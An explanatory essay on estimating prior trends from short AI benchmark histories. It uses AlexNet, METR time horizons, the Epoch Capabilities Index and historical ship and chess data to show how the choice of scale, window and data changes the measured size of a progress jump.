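# Estimating the prior trend from short AI benchmark histories, and how it changes the measured size of a jump

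## What does it mean to say that an AI benchmark result jumped ahead of its trend?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right, though some benchmarks count errors instead. Researchers run successive systems on the same benchmark, and the dated scores form its benchmark history. A record is a result better than every earlier result on the same benchmark.

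The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in scores over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Measuring the size of a leap requires a prior trend, which is the rate and shape of progress that an analyst estimates from earlier results. The jump size is the number of years the prior trend would have needed to produce the new gain, minus the number of years that actually passed. For example, a post about the same model on the forum LessWrong is titled *Over eight months of progress in two*. By that claim, the gain would have taken more than eight months at the old rate but took two, so the jump size is a little over six months.

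Progress can be fast without jumping ahead of its trend. If scores have doubled every year and the new score is double last year's, the jump size is zero, even if the system is impressive.

People measure jumps largely because they disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. The research group AI Impacts collected historical cases of abrupt technological progress for this reason in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group argues that if advanced AI comes with a large jump, it is more likely to shift power, to arrive sooner than forecasters predict and to be dangerous. It argues that researchers should then worry less about when present trends reach human level and more about how to get a warning. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts adds that some scenarios, such as one party gaining a decisive lead,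 arguably require a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely such a jump is.

In 2026 it was still an open question whether AI abilities rise steadily or jump. A team led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens examined thousands of real work tasks and found AI abilities rising steadily, as HyperAI reported in *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that language models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. That evidence is about how fast abilities rise, and even a rise that fast could follow its prior trend exactly.

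Jump sizes could also matter for regulation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common safety threshold for AI that automates AI research. The proposed procedure is to quantify AI progress, determine a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. If a company's obligations depend on that check, they also depend on the baseline.

### From a gain to a number of years

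AI Impacts, which calls a jump a "discontinuity", describes its procedure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The procedure works for anything with dated results, and the group has used it on ship sizes and explosives as well as on AI.

The first step is to choose a metric, which can make a large difference to the size of the jump. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, but tentatively doubts that it was a large jump when measured by cost.

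Next, a researcher decides what shape the earlier points make and how far back to include them, a stretch called the window. AI Impacts does this by judgement. Its researchers expect a trend to be linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They treat it as linear if it does not curve upward, and lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they might judge a 1992 result against linear progress since 1967. They reconsider the choice at each new point, and use a rule of thumb to decide when a burst of fast progress counts as a new trend.

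The prior rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the window. The remaining steps are arithmetic:

jump size = (new score − last score) ÷ prior rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the last result was 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years passed, so the jump size is 95 years. Equivalently, the trend predicted 610 units by now, and the new result exceeds that by 190 units, or 95 years of progress. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies with logarithms of the scores in place of the scores and a growth rate in place of units per year.

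Calculating the jump size involves dividing by the prior rate, so errors in the rate carry over almost directly to the result. With the same scores and dates, the jump in the example becomes 195 years if the prior rate is 1 unit a year, and 45 years if it is 4 units a year. As the rate approaches zero, the jump size grows without limit, which is why AI Impacts deals separately with metrics that start from nothing. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on this measure.

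AI Impacts calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last results in the window. A line of best fit through the same window can give a different rate. Suppose the 2 units a year in the example came from three earlier results: 500 at the start, 590 ten years later, and 600 forty years after that. The average is 2 because the results rose 100 units in 50 years, but a least-squares line through them rises only 1.5 units a year, which makes the jump 128 years instead of 95. AI Impacts defends the simpler average by saying that its researchers have already chosen a window in which it is a reasonable guide to a normal year's progress. My invented series would be a poor choice for such a window, since nearly all its progress came in the first decade.

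A researcher who noticed this might start the window at 590, estimate a trend of a quarter of a unit per year, and report a jump of 795 years.

Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, a sudden result counts as a jump only if it is ahead of the trend for its date. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the jump size is zero.

### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

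AI Impacts judges a point only if there are at least two earlier points, because one point gives no rate. It also does not judge points where it suspects that earlier data are missing or where the value is too ambiguous, though these points can still help to establish the trend for later ones.

Indirect evidence can sometimes make up for a missing history. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships to compare with the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858. But it had the sizes of Royal Navy ships, and it knew that a recent navy ship had been the largest in the world. Since the world's largest ship was always at least as big as the navy's largest, the world record could not recently have grown much faster than the navy's. Even at the navy's rate of growth, the Great Eastern was far ahead of the trend.

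AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. These thresholds are round numbers for sorting jumps, and they don't measure how well the data support the trend. AI Impacts therefore adds a separate label, "robust", when a researcher judges that a jump is a clear departure from an established trend. The label exists because sparse or irregular data leave much uncertainty about the best trend, so it is unsurprising when a new point misses one particular line through them.

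Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more but judged only 20 of them robust. Of the 39 jumps of a century or more, it judged 14 robust. The group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are elsewhere. The weakness of the "robust" label is that it relies on one person's visual judgment, with no stated error rate.

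It also guards only against seeing a false change, and sparse data can just as easily hide a real one. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster progress on three metrics but not on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. It noted that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and so had little statistical power to detect a break.

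### Measuring jumps beyond a single benchmark

Thresholds of ten and a hundred years don't suit percentage scores well, because scores can't go above 100%. Suppose scores on a test rose from 40% to 60% in two years, or 10 points a year, and the next result comes a year later. Even a score of 100% would be a gain of only 40 points, which is four years of progress and a jump size of three. On this linear trend, no system could be ten years ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Two measures that often appear in arguments about AI progress are meant to avoid this problem.

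The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. According to its *Methodology*, the calculation assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

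*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to those times, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, an exponential prior trend. A hypothetical model released six months after the previous best, with eight times its horizon, would represent three doublings, or 21 months of progress at that rate. The jump size would therefore be 15 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would put the same model only six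 months ahead. The two doubling times probably differ because they cover different periods, as the 2025 paper had already noted a possible acceleration from 2024.

Neither measure has a fixed scale. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so new results can slightly shift the scores of old models, and the prior trend shifts with them. One problem with time horizons is that equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

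Corrections to the method can also change the newest results more than the old ones. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR described a modelling mistake. Fixing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. At seven months per doubling, a 20% cut equals a little over two months of progress. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks.

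### Three choices behind the prior trend

Whatever the scale, an analyst has to choose the shape of the trend, the period it covers and the data to include. AI Impacts' older cases give an idea of how much each choice can matter.

The ship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, it was 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on how size is measured. The shape of the trend is also in question for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system.

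The measured size of a jump in the land speed record depends on which past records are used to fit the trend. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it fit one linear trend to all the records. When it split the same history into several linear trends, it found four such jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which data are used to set the trend. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time. For an AI benchmark, the corresponding choice is whether to include only results that set a record (a record-only series) or all results (an all-submission series).

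## How short are AI benchmark histories?

Most AI benchmarks have only a few dated results, and even fewer that set a record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues, 2022) covers computer vision and language processing benchmarks on Papers with Code, a website that gathered published scores. The first version of the paper covered 1,688 benchmarks, 66% of which had results at three or more different dates. The final version covered 3,765, and the share fell to 51%. AI Impacts wants at least two earlier results before it judges a new one, so about half of these benchmarks have too few results to measure a jump by that standard.

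The same researchers sorted benchmarks by whether their records rose steadily, rose early and then stalled, or stalled for a long time before a burst. Only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks had enough records to sort. In the first version, which sorted 115 benchmarks that report accuracy, 81 had risen early and then stalled, 23 had risen steadily, and 11 had stalled before a burst. The most common kind of history can therefore look long but contain only a few results that show progress.

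Some datasets were also used much more than others. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the median number of papers reporting results by mid-2022 was 14 for a sample of 20 popular datasets and two for a sample of 20 unpopular ones.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, counted only records. Their data, also from Papers with Code, run to November 2021 and contain 1,552 improvements on a previous record across 435 benchmarks, or 3.6 per benchmark. The most improved benchmarks had around 15 improvements according to the paper's introduction, but at most 13 according to its data description. Only 254 of the 435 had four or more records. Erdil and Sevilla also found 25 histories in speedrunning, the competitive sport of finishing video games as fast as possible, that had at least 50 world records each and averaged 69. The AI histories were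 too short to show which of two curves better described how improvements shrink over time.

Both counts end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then companies have mostly announced their scores in press releases and blog posts, and have not settled on the same tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one company, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Independent testers may have run more models on some of them, but an analyst who relied on that year's announcements would have only one release date for about 89 of the benchmarks.

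Benchmarks that many developers use accumulate scores quickly. The 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' dataset have scores for an average of 35 models each. But most scores don't set a record. Epoch AI found that only 17 of 149 models released over four years set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Even fewer records are available to judge any one model. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, where GPT-4 counts as the first truly leading model, o1-mini's prior trend consists of five records, one in March 2023 and four between February and June 2024.

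### Why the histories stay short

Developers learn little from a benchmark once their best models score close to the maximum, so they stop reporting it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) followed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Companies tended to mention a benchmark less often in later announcements, or drop it, once their models did well on it. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of the benchmarks. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. The benchmarks that still had room for a large gain were therefore almost all less than two years old.

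Some benchmarks saturate even sooner. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of 60 language benchmarks as saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separate the top five models. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated.

That definition is generous because Akhtar and colleagues estimate the random error in a score using the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test of 1,000 questions as though it had about 32. If the top model scores 90% on such a test, they count the test as saturated when the fifth model is within about five points. With the real number of questions, the gap would have to be less than one point. They found that this choice barely affects how benchmarks rank by saturation, but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same one of their five categories. The finding that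 young benchmarks saturate therefore probably holds, but the exact share is unreliable.

When developers move to a new benchmark, it has almost no past scores. Researchers could add them by running old models on it, but they seldom do. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after dropping every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Companies also withdraw old models, so outsiders can no longer test them.

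Running old models on a newer benchmark would not always help an analyst estimate the prior trend. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Adding those scores would extend the benchmark's history without giving a usable rate of progress.

In one analysis, Epoch AI tried to extend the ECI further back by including models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. It found only two models from 2019 and 2020, so it began the series in December 2021. Some of the added scores are almost meaningless. For example, OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from 2022, has an ECI of 50 with an interval from 10 to 119. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* extended the ECI back only to March 2022, by adding a single result, for GPT-3.5.

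Some benchmarks are contests with a fixed timetable. CASP, the main contest for predicting protein shapes, takes place every two years, so a decade of it gives results for only five or six dates, however many teams enter. The ImageNet image recognition contest ran annually from 2010, so there were only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's in 2012.

### Errors in the few results there are

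With a long history, one wrong or missing point makes little difference. With four points it can decide the answer.

Missing results are common. To see how complete Papers with Code was, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues picked 20 datasets and read a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new record, which suggests that about 291 of the 7,595 did. The website had records from 95, or roughly a third of that estimate. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Either way, many of the histories in both of the older counts have gaps.

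A missing record can greatly change the measured jump size if progress was uneven, but has no effect if progress was perfectly even, because the remaining points lie on the same line. For example, suppose a benchmark's yearly records were 50, 52 and 70, and the next year's result is 90. The prior rate is 10 points a year, so the 20-point gain equals two years of progress. It took one year, so the jump size is one year. If the database lacks the 70, the prior rate falls to 2 points a year and the gain rises to 38 points, or 19 years of progress. That gain took two years, so the jump size becomes 17 years.

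Recent leaderboards have gaps too. Akhtar and colleagues found that many are out of date and may omit newly released models. The missing results are then likely to be the ones just before the result an analyst wants to judge, as in the example.

Even where a score exists, sources can report different values for it. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which covers tests of AI for the physical world, draws on 405 published scores. The published values conflicted for 25 of them, and the audit used the median. One reason is that a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different rules. For example, Akhtar and colleagues describe tests in which another AI model marks the answers, and that model's instructions differ between leaderboards.

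A benchmark's questions can also change. Deveci and Ataman describe developers moving from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to MATH-500, which uses 500 of them. An analyst who joins the two histories may mistake a difference in difficulty for progress, but keeping them separate leaves two shorter histories.

Dates in benchmark histories are not fully reliable because researchers often publish a score some time after they obtain it. A constant delay doesn't change the rate or the elapsed time, since it shifts every point equally, but a shrinking delay makes a jump look larger than it was. For example, if older records appeared in papers six months after the work, and a company announces the new one in a blog post the same week, the elapsed time looks six months too short and the jump six months too large. Baack and colleagues describe this shift from peer-reviewed papers to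 company posts, so histories that span it may well contain the error.

Release dates differ between lists as well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set an ECI record in spring 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it on 16 April. Epoch AI dates the Gemini model to 9 April in its earlier dataset and to 31 March in the September 2026 one, so the two records are either 7 or 16 days apart. The difference hardly affects a trend over several years, but the longer gap more than halves the measured rate of progress between those two records.

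The shifts in old ECI scores can also change the measured size of a gain. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 153.99 in the earlier dataset and 153.06 in the later one. The drop is small for an index whose best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. But the model's lead over the previous record, GPT-5 Pro, fell from 3.66 points to 2.77, so about a quarter of the gain disappeared. GPT-5.2, which had been two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, moved slightly ahead of it.

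The way Epoch AI lists a model can matter much more than that. The earlier dataset has one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.32 and a date in May 2024. The later dataset splits it into a May version with 127.17 and a September version with 132.69. The high score apparently belonged to the September version, which came out 12 days after o1-mini and so cannot be part of o1-mini's prior trend. AI Impacts' formula, with GPT-4 as the first result in the window, gives very different jumps for o1-mini in the two datasets:

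| | Earlier dataset | September 2026 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Last record before o1-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.32 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 |
| Prior rate (points a year) | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| o1-mini's gain (points) | 4.11 | 6.64 |
| Jump size | about 5 months | about 2 years |

The score of o1-mini differs by only 0.2 points between the two, so nearly all of the change in its jump size comes from the entry for another company's model.

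## How much does the assumed shape of the trend change the size of a jump?

Analysts who agree on every score and date can still get different jump sizes if they assume different shapes for the prior trend. The 2012 ImageNet contest, won by the neural network AlexNet, is a good example because there were only two earlier results. The best program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012.

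### AlexNet on four scales

The simplest prior trend is a straight line through the two earlier error rates. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, which is 3.9 years of progress at the old rate. One year passed, so the jump size is 2.9 years.

An analyst could equally assume that the error falls by the same proportion each year. Between 2010 and 2011 it fell by 8.5% of its value. At that rate, the error would take 5.1 years to fall from 25.8% to 16.4%, so the jump size is 4.1 years.

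This second trend is an exponential, because each year's error is the previous year's multiplied by the same number, here 0.915. It becomes a straight line if the analyst plots the logarithm of the error, since taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

error = a × b^t is the same as log(error) = log(a) + t × log(b)

A straight line on log error is therefore the same as an exponential on raw error. Straight lines on other scales also become curves on raw error. One divided by the error rate is the average number of images per mistake, which went from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1. A straight line on that scale is a curve on raw error that falls more and more slowly. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the success rate, and a straight line on that scale is an S-curve on raw error that flattens near 0% and 100%.

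| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Jump size (years) | Error the trend gives for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 23.4% |
| Log odds of an error | 0.122 | 0.572 | 3.7 | 23.5% |
| Log of error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 | 23.6% |
| One divided by error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 | 23.8% |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports a jump of 3 years for raw error, 4 for log error and 6 for one divided by error. These figures match the table after rounding.

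Measured in years, the largest jump in the table is about twice the smallest, even though the four trends predict nearly the same error for 2012. AlexNet was 7.0 to 7.4 points ahead of all of them. Converting that lead into years requires extending each trend until it reaches AlexNet's 16.4% error. The straight line on raw error reaches it 2.9 years after AlexNet did, and the straight line on one divided by error reaches it after 5.7 years. No earlier data cover that stretch of the curve, so the estimate in years depends on the assumed shape.

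AI Impacts thought raw error was the least plausible of its three scales, because it treats a cut in the error rate from 50% to 49% the same as a cut from 2% to 1%, though the first should be easier. The second cut counts as 34 times as much progress as the first on the log scale, and 1,225 times as much on one divided by error. This is a good argument against raw error, but it doesn't show which of the other two scales is better, and the sizes they give for AlexNet's jump differ by more than a year and a half.

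It also sets no upper limit. The more a scale stretches out low error rates, the larger AlexNet's gain looks relative to the previous year's gain. If progress were measured as one divided by the cube of the error rate, the jump would be 11 years, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. I know of no reason to expect image recognition to follow that curve, but two earlier results are too few to rule it out. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

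The choice of entry also affects the size of the jump, but less than the assumed shape of the trend does. AlexNet's team also submitted a version trained on extra images, and it had an error rate of 15.3%. With that figure, the jump ranges from 3.4 years on raw error to 7.1 years on one divided by error.

### A trend that reaches infinity

All the curves in the table bend fairly gently. A sharper bend can change a jump far more, as with the steamship Great Eastern. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* estimates that the ship measured 22,990 tons on an old measure of cargo capacity. The Great Eastern was 416 years early against an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. It was 407 years early by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

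But the navy's ships had been growing at an increasing percentage rate. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of their tonnage fell in roughly a straight line over time. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the fitted tonnage becomes infinite. The Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead of this hyperbolic trend by tonnage, or 13 by displacement.

We can learn very little about the ship from the 11-year jump. A jump's size is the date when the trend would have reached the new result minus the date when the result arrived. If the trend reaches every possible size by 1869, then no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years early, however large it is. The same limit applies to HMS Warrior, an iron warship of 1860, which was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage and nine years ahead of the hyperbola.

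Later ships give a rough check on both shapes. No ship exceeded the Great Eastern's gross tonnage, a different measure of size, until 1901. The exponential trend predicted a ship of the Great Eastern's size in 2274, and the hyperbola predicted one in 1869. Neither was close, and the hyperbola was bound to fail soon because it predicted infinitely large ships. It may still have described the navy's progress before 1858 better than the exponential did, though AI Impacts could not explain why ship sizes would follow such a curve.

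For most of its cases, AI Impacts avoids this problem by defaulting to a straight line or an exponential, and its researchers generally don't look for a curve that fits better. They modeled the tonnage series as a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential afterwards. The series has eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against that trend, but none when measured against the hyperbola.

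I think the defaults are sensible because they stop an analyst from picking whichever curve gives the most striking result, and they make cases easier to compare. But they don't make a jump of 416 years more certain, and readers need to know that the figure depends on the default.

A single equation covers the linear, exponential and hyperbolic shapes:

growth per year = k × A^r

Here A is the current level, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly growth depends on A. If r is 0, growth is the same every year and the trend is linear. If r is 1, growth is proportional to A and the trend is exponential. If r is above 1, the trend is a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve AI Impacts fitted to tonnage has an r of 4, so doubling the size of the largest ship would make growth 16 times as fast.

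Economists have called exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires r to be exactly 1, which suggests that it should be rare. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this conclusion comes mostly from the assumed equation. If growth is instead proportional to A × log(A), the level rises faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress that speeds up on a log scale therefore isn't necessarily hyperbolic. This matters for the measured jump because only a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date puts a fixed limit on the jump's size.

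### Is there a natural scale?

Researchers could avoid arguing about curves by finding a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of progress. They have proposed several, and the choice can change what they conclude from the same data. Constantin, who wrote a series of posts on AI progress, first described image recognition as slowing down because accuracy was rising by fewer points each year. After switching to the negative logarithm of the error rate, Constantin found that ImageNet progress looked like a straight line. The two scales give different pictures because accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%, however fast the remaining errors disappear.

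Chess has a better-established scale, the Elo rating, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten defends an earlier argument that chess programs had improved linearly for decades, by about 50 Elo points a year, even though computers had improved exponentially.

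Some of Felten's readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepts that this can't be settled mathematically. Anyone can replace Elo with an exponential version, which Felten calls ExpElo, and predict games equally well from the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the ExpElo rating by about 1.33, so programs that gain 50 points a year improve linearly in Elo and by about a third each year in ExpElo.

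Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. Another reader, Sami Liedes, replied that players can only be ranked from worse to better, so any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this is arguably right for chess, but said that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. The error rate is a natural measure, but in the case of AlexNet, AI Impacts had good reason to doubt that it should fall in a straight line.

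The dispute is partly irrelevant to measuring a jump. Suppose the best program's rating went from 3300 to 3350 in one year and then to 3550 in the next. On Elo with a linear trend, the 200-point gain is four years of progress in one year, so the jump size is three years. ExpElo with an exponential trend also gives three years, because it is the same trend on a different scale. The jump size changes only if the analyst switches to ExpElo but keeps a linear trend, which gives 7.6 years. A report of a "linear trend" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

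Probably the best reason to use Elo for chess is that progress on that scale followed a straight line for decades in Felten's earlier graph. Extending a line that long by a few years is reasonable, whether or not the scale measures skill in any deeper sense. Three results on a benchmark are too few to justify a choice of scale in this way.

A trend may end even after being linear for a long time. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of around 3600, when the best programs were at about 3400 to 3500. If that estimate was right, progress at 50 points a year could continue for only a few more years, and no program could have been far ahead of the trend.

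The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the same question about equal steps. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the spacing comes from an assumption about how capability turns into benchmark scores. The index uses a logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a logistic curve, the gain from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is about equal to the gain from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves space these scores differently. Suppose yearly scores on one benchmark were 50%, 73% and 95%. With the logistic curve, the last gain is about twice the one before, so the jump size is about one year. The S-curve from the normal distribution, which statisticians also use for this purpose, gives about 0.7 years.

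For the ECI as a whole, the difference is probably smaller, since most models have middling scores on at least some benchmarks, and the two curves nearly agree for middling scores. A more serious problem is that Epoch AI gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would show which models were better but not by how much, so we couldn't use them to calculate a rate of progress or the size of a jump.

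Although METR's time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, the analyst still has to decide whether equal differences or equal multiples count as equal progress. An exponential trend assumes equal multiples do. In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a rise in time horizon from 4 minutes to 15 may be quite a small improvement, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, would count the same rise as 13 months of progress. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that each doubling represents the same gain in ability, not that time horizons have grown exponentially.

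### Can the data settle the shape?

Data can at least rule out some trend shapes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 has a time horizon of 2 seconds, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 29 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, which came out six weeks later, has 39 minutes. A straight line from GPT-2 to Claude rises by 5 minutes a year and puts o1 1.9 years ahead of trend. An exponential through the same two models doubles every seven months and puts o1 only seven weeks ahead.

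In this case the straight line is wrong. METR fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and the linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, so it accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A seven-week jump for o1 is therefore much more believable than a two-year one.

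A trend line with a high R² can still miss individual points by more than the jump being measured. If the logarithms had a standard deviation of about three doublings, a line with an R² of 0.96 would typically miss by 0.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about four months of progress, more than twice the jump just measured for o1.

METR also considered more flexible curves but decided against them. With only 12 models and such a good fit from two parameters, it thought extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. For example, a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit the existing data at least as well, even if progress is really exponential. AlexNet is the extreme case because only two results came before it, and any curve with two adjustable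 parameters can pass exactly through both.

Another curve that METR considered was the S-curve, which rises at first and later levels off. Its usual formula is:

level = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here m is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to slow down, and k sets how steep it is. Long before that date, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the curve is approximately the ceiling multiplied by e^(k × (t − m)), which is an ordinary exponential.

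The S-curve and its matching exponential stay close for a long time. When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 11% higher, which is less than the 20% change that METR made to some recent time horizons when it corrected a modelling mistake. By then the ceiling is little more than three doublings away. When the S-curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high, but an analyst needs results from about that stage to see the difference. METR concluded that predicting when or whether a plateau would come was essentially impossible without any sign of levelling off.

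In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve grew fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison heavily favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared errors in minutes, so the models with long time horizons dominated the fit. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so the same percentage error counts equally for every model. In squared minutes, missing o3's horizon of 110 minutes by 10% counts eleven times as much as overestimating GPT-2's by a factor of a hundred. The comparison scores both curves in squared minutes, which METR's curve was not fitted to minimise. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues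 acknowledge both problems and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The simple S-curve had the smallest error on the old data but predicted the next few months poorly. Such a curve levels off at twice its height on the date of fastest growth. With that date in April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of a little under two hours, the ceiling would have been roughly four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR employee, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve.

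Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The idea is that a new technology can take over just as an older one levels off, so a series of S-curves looks like continuous exponential growth. The model dates the fastest growth in basic abilities to November 2024 and in reasoning to June 2026. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the two were hard to tell apart using results from early 2026.

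It did not fit especially well, though. Its mean squared error was 204, better than METR's 340 but much worse than the simple S-curve's 27. A version with two exponentials had an error of 2,875, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. They measured all these errors on the same models they used to fit the curves. A stricter test would fit each curve to the earlier models and compare its predictions with the later ones, but with 15 models, few would be left to test on.

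Choosing a scale by fit alone can mislead, as ImageNet shows. After AlexNet in 2012, the winning error rate fell by 4.7 points to 11.7% in 2013 and by 5.0 points to 6.7% in 2014. These three results lie almost exactly on a straight line in raw error, the scale that AI Impacts considered least plausible. Extending that line would take the error below zero before the 2016 contest.

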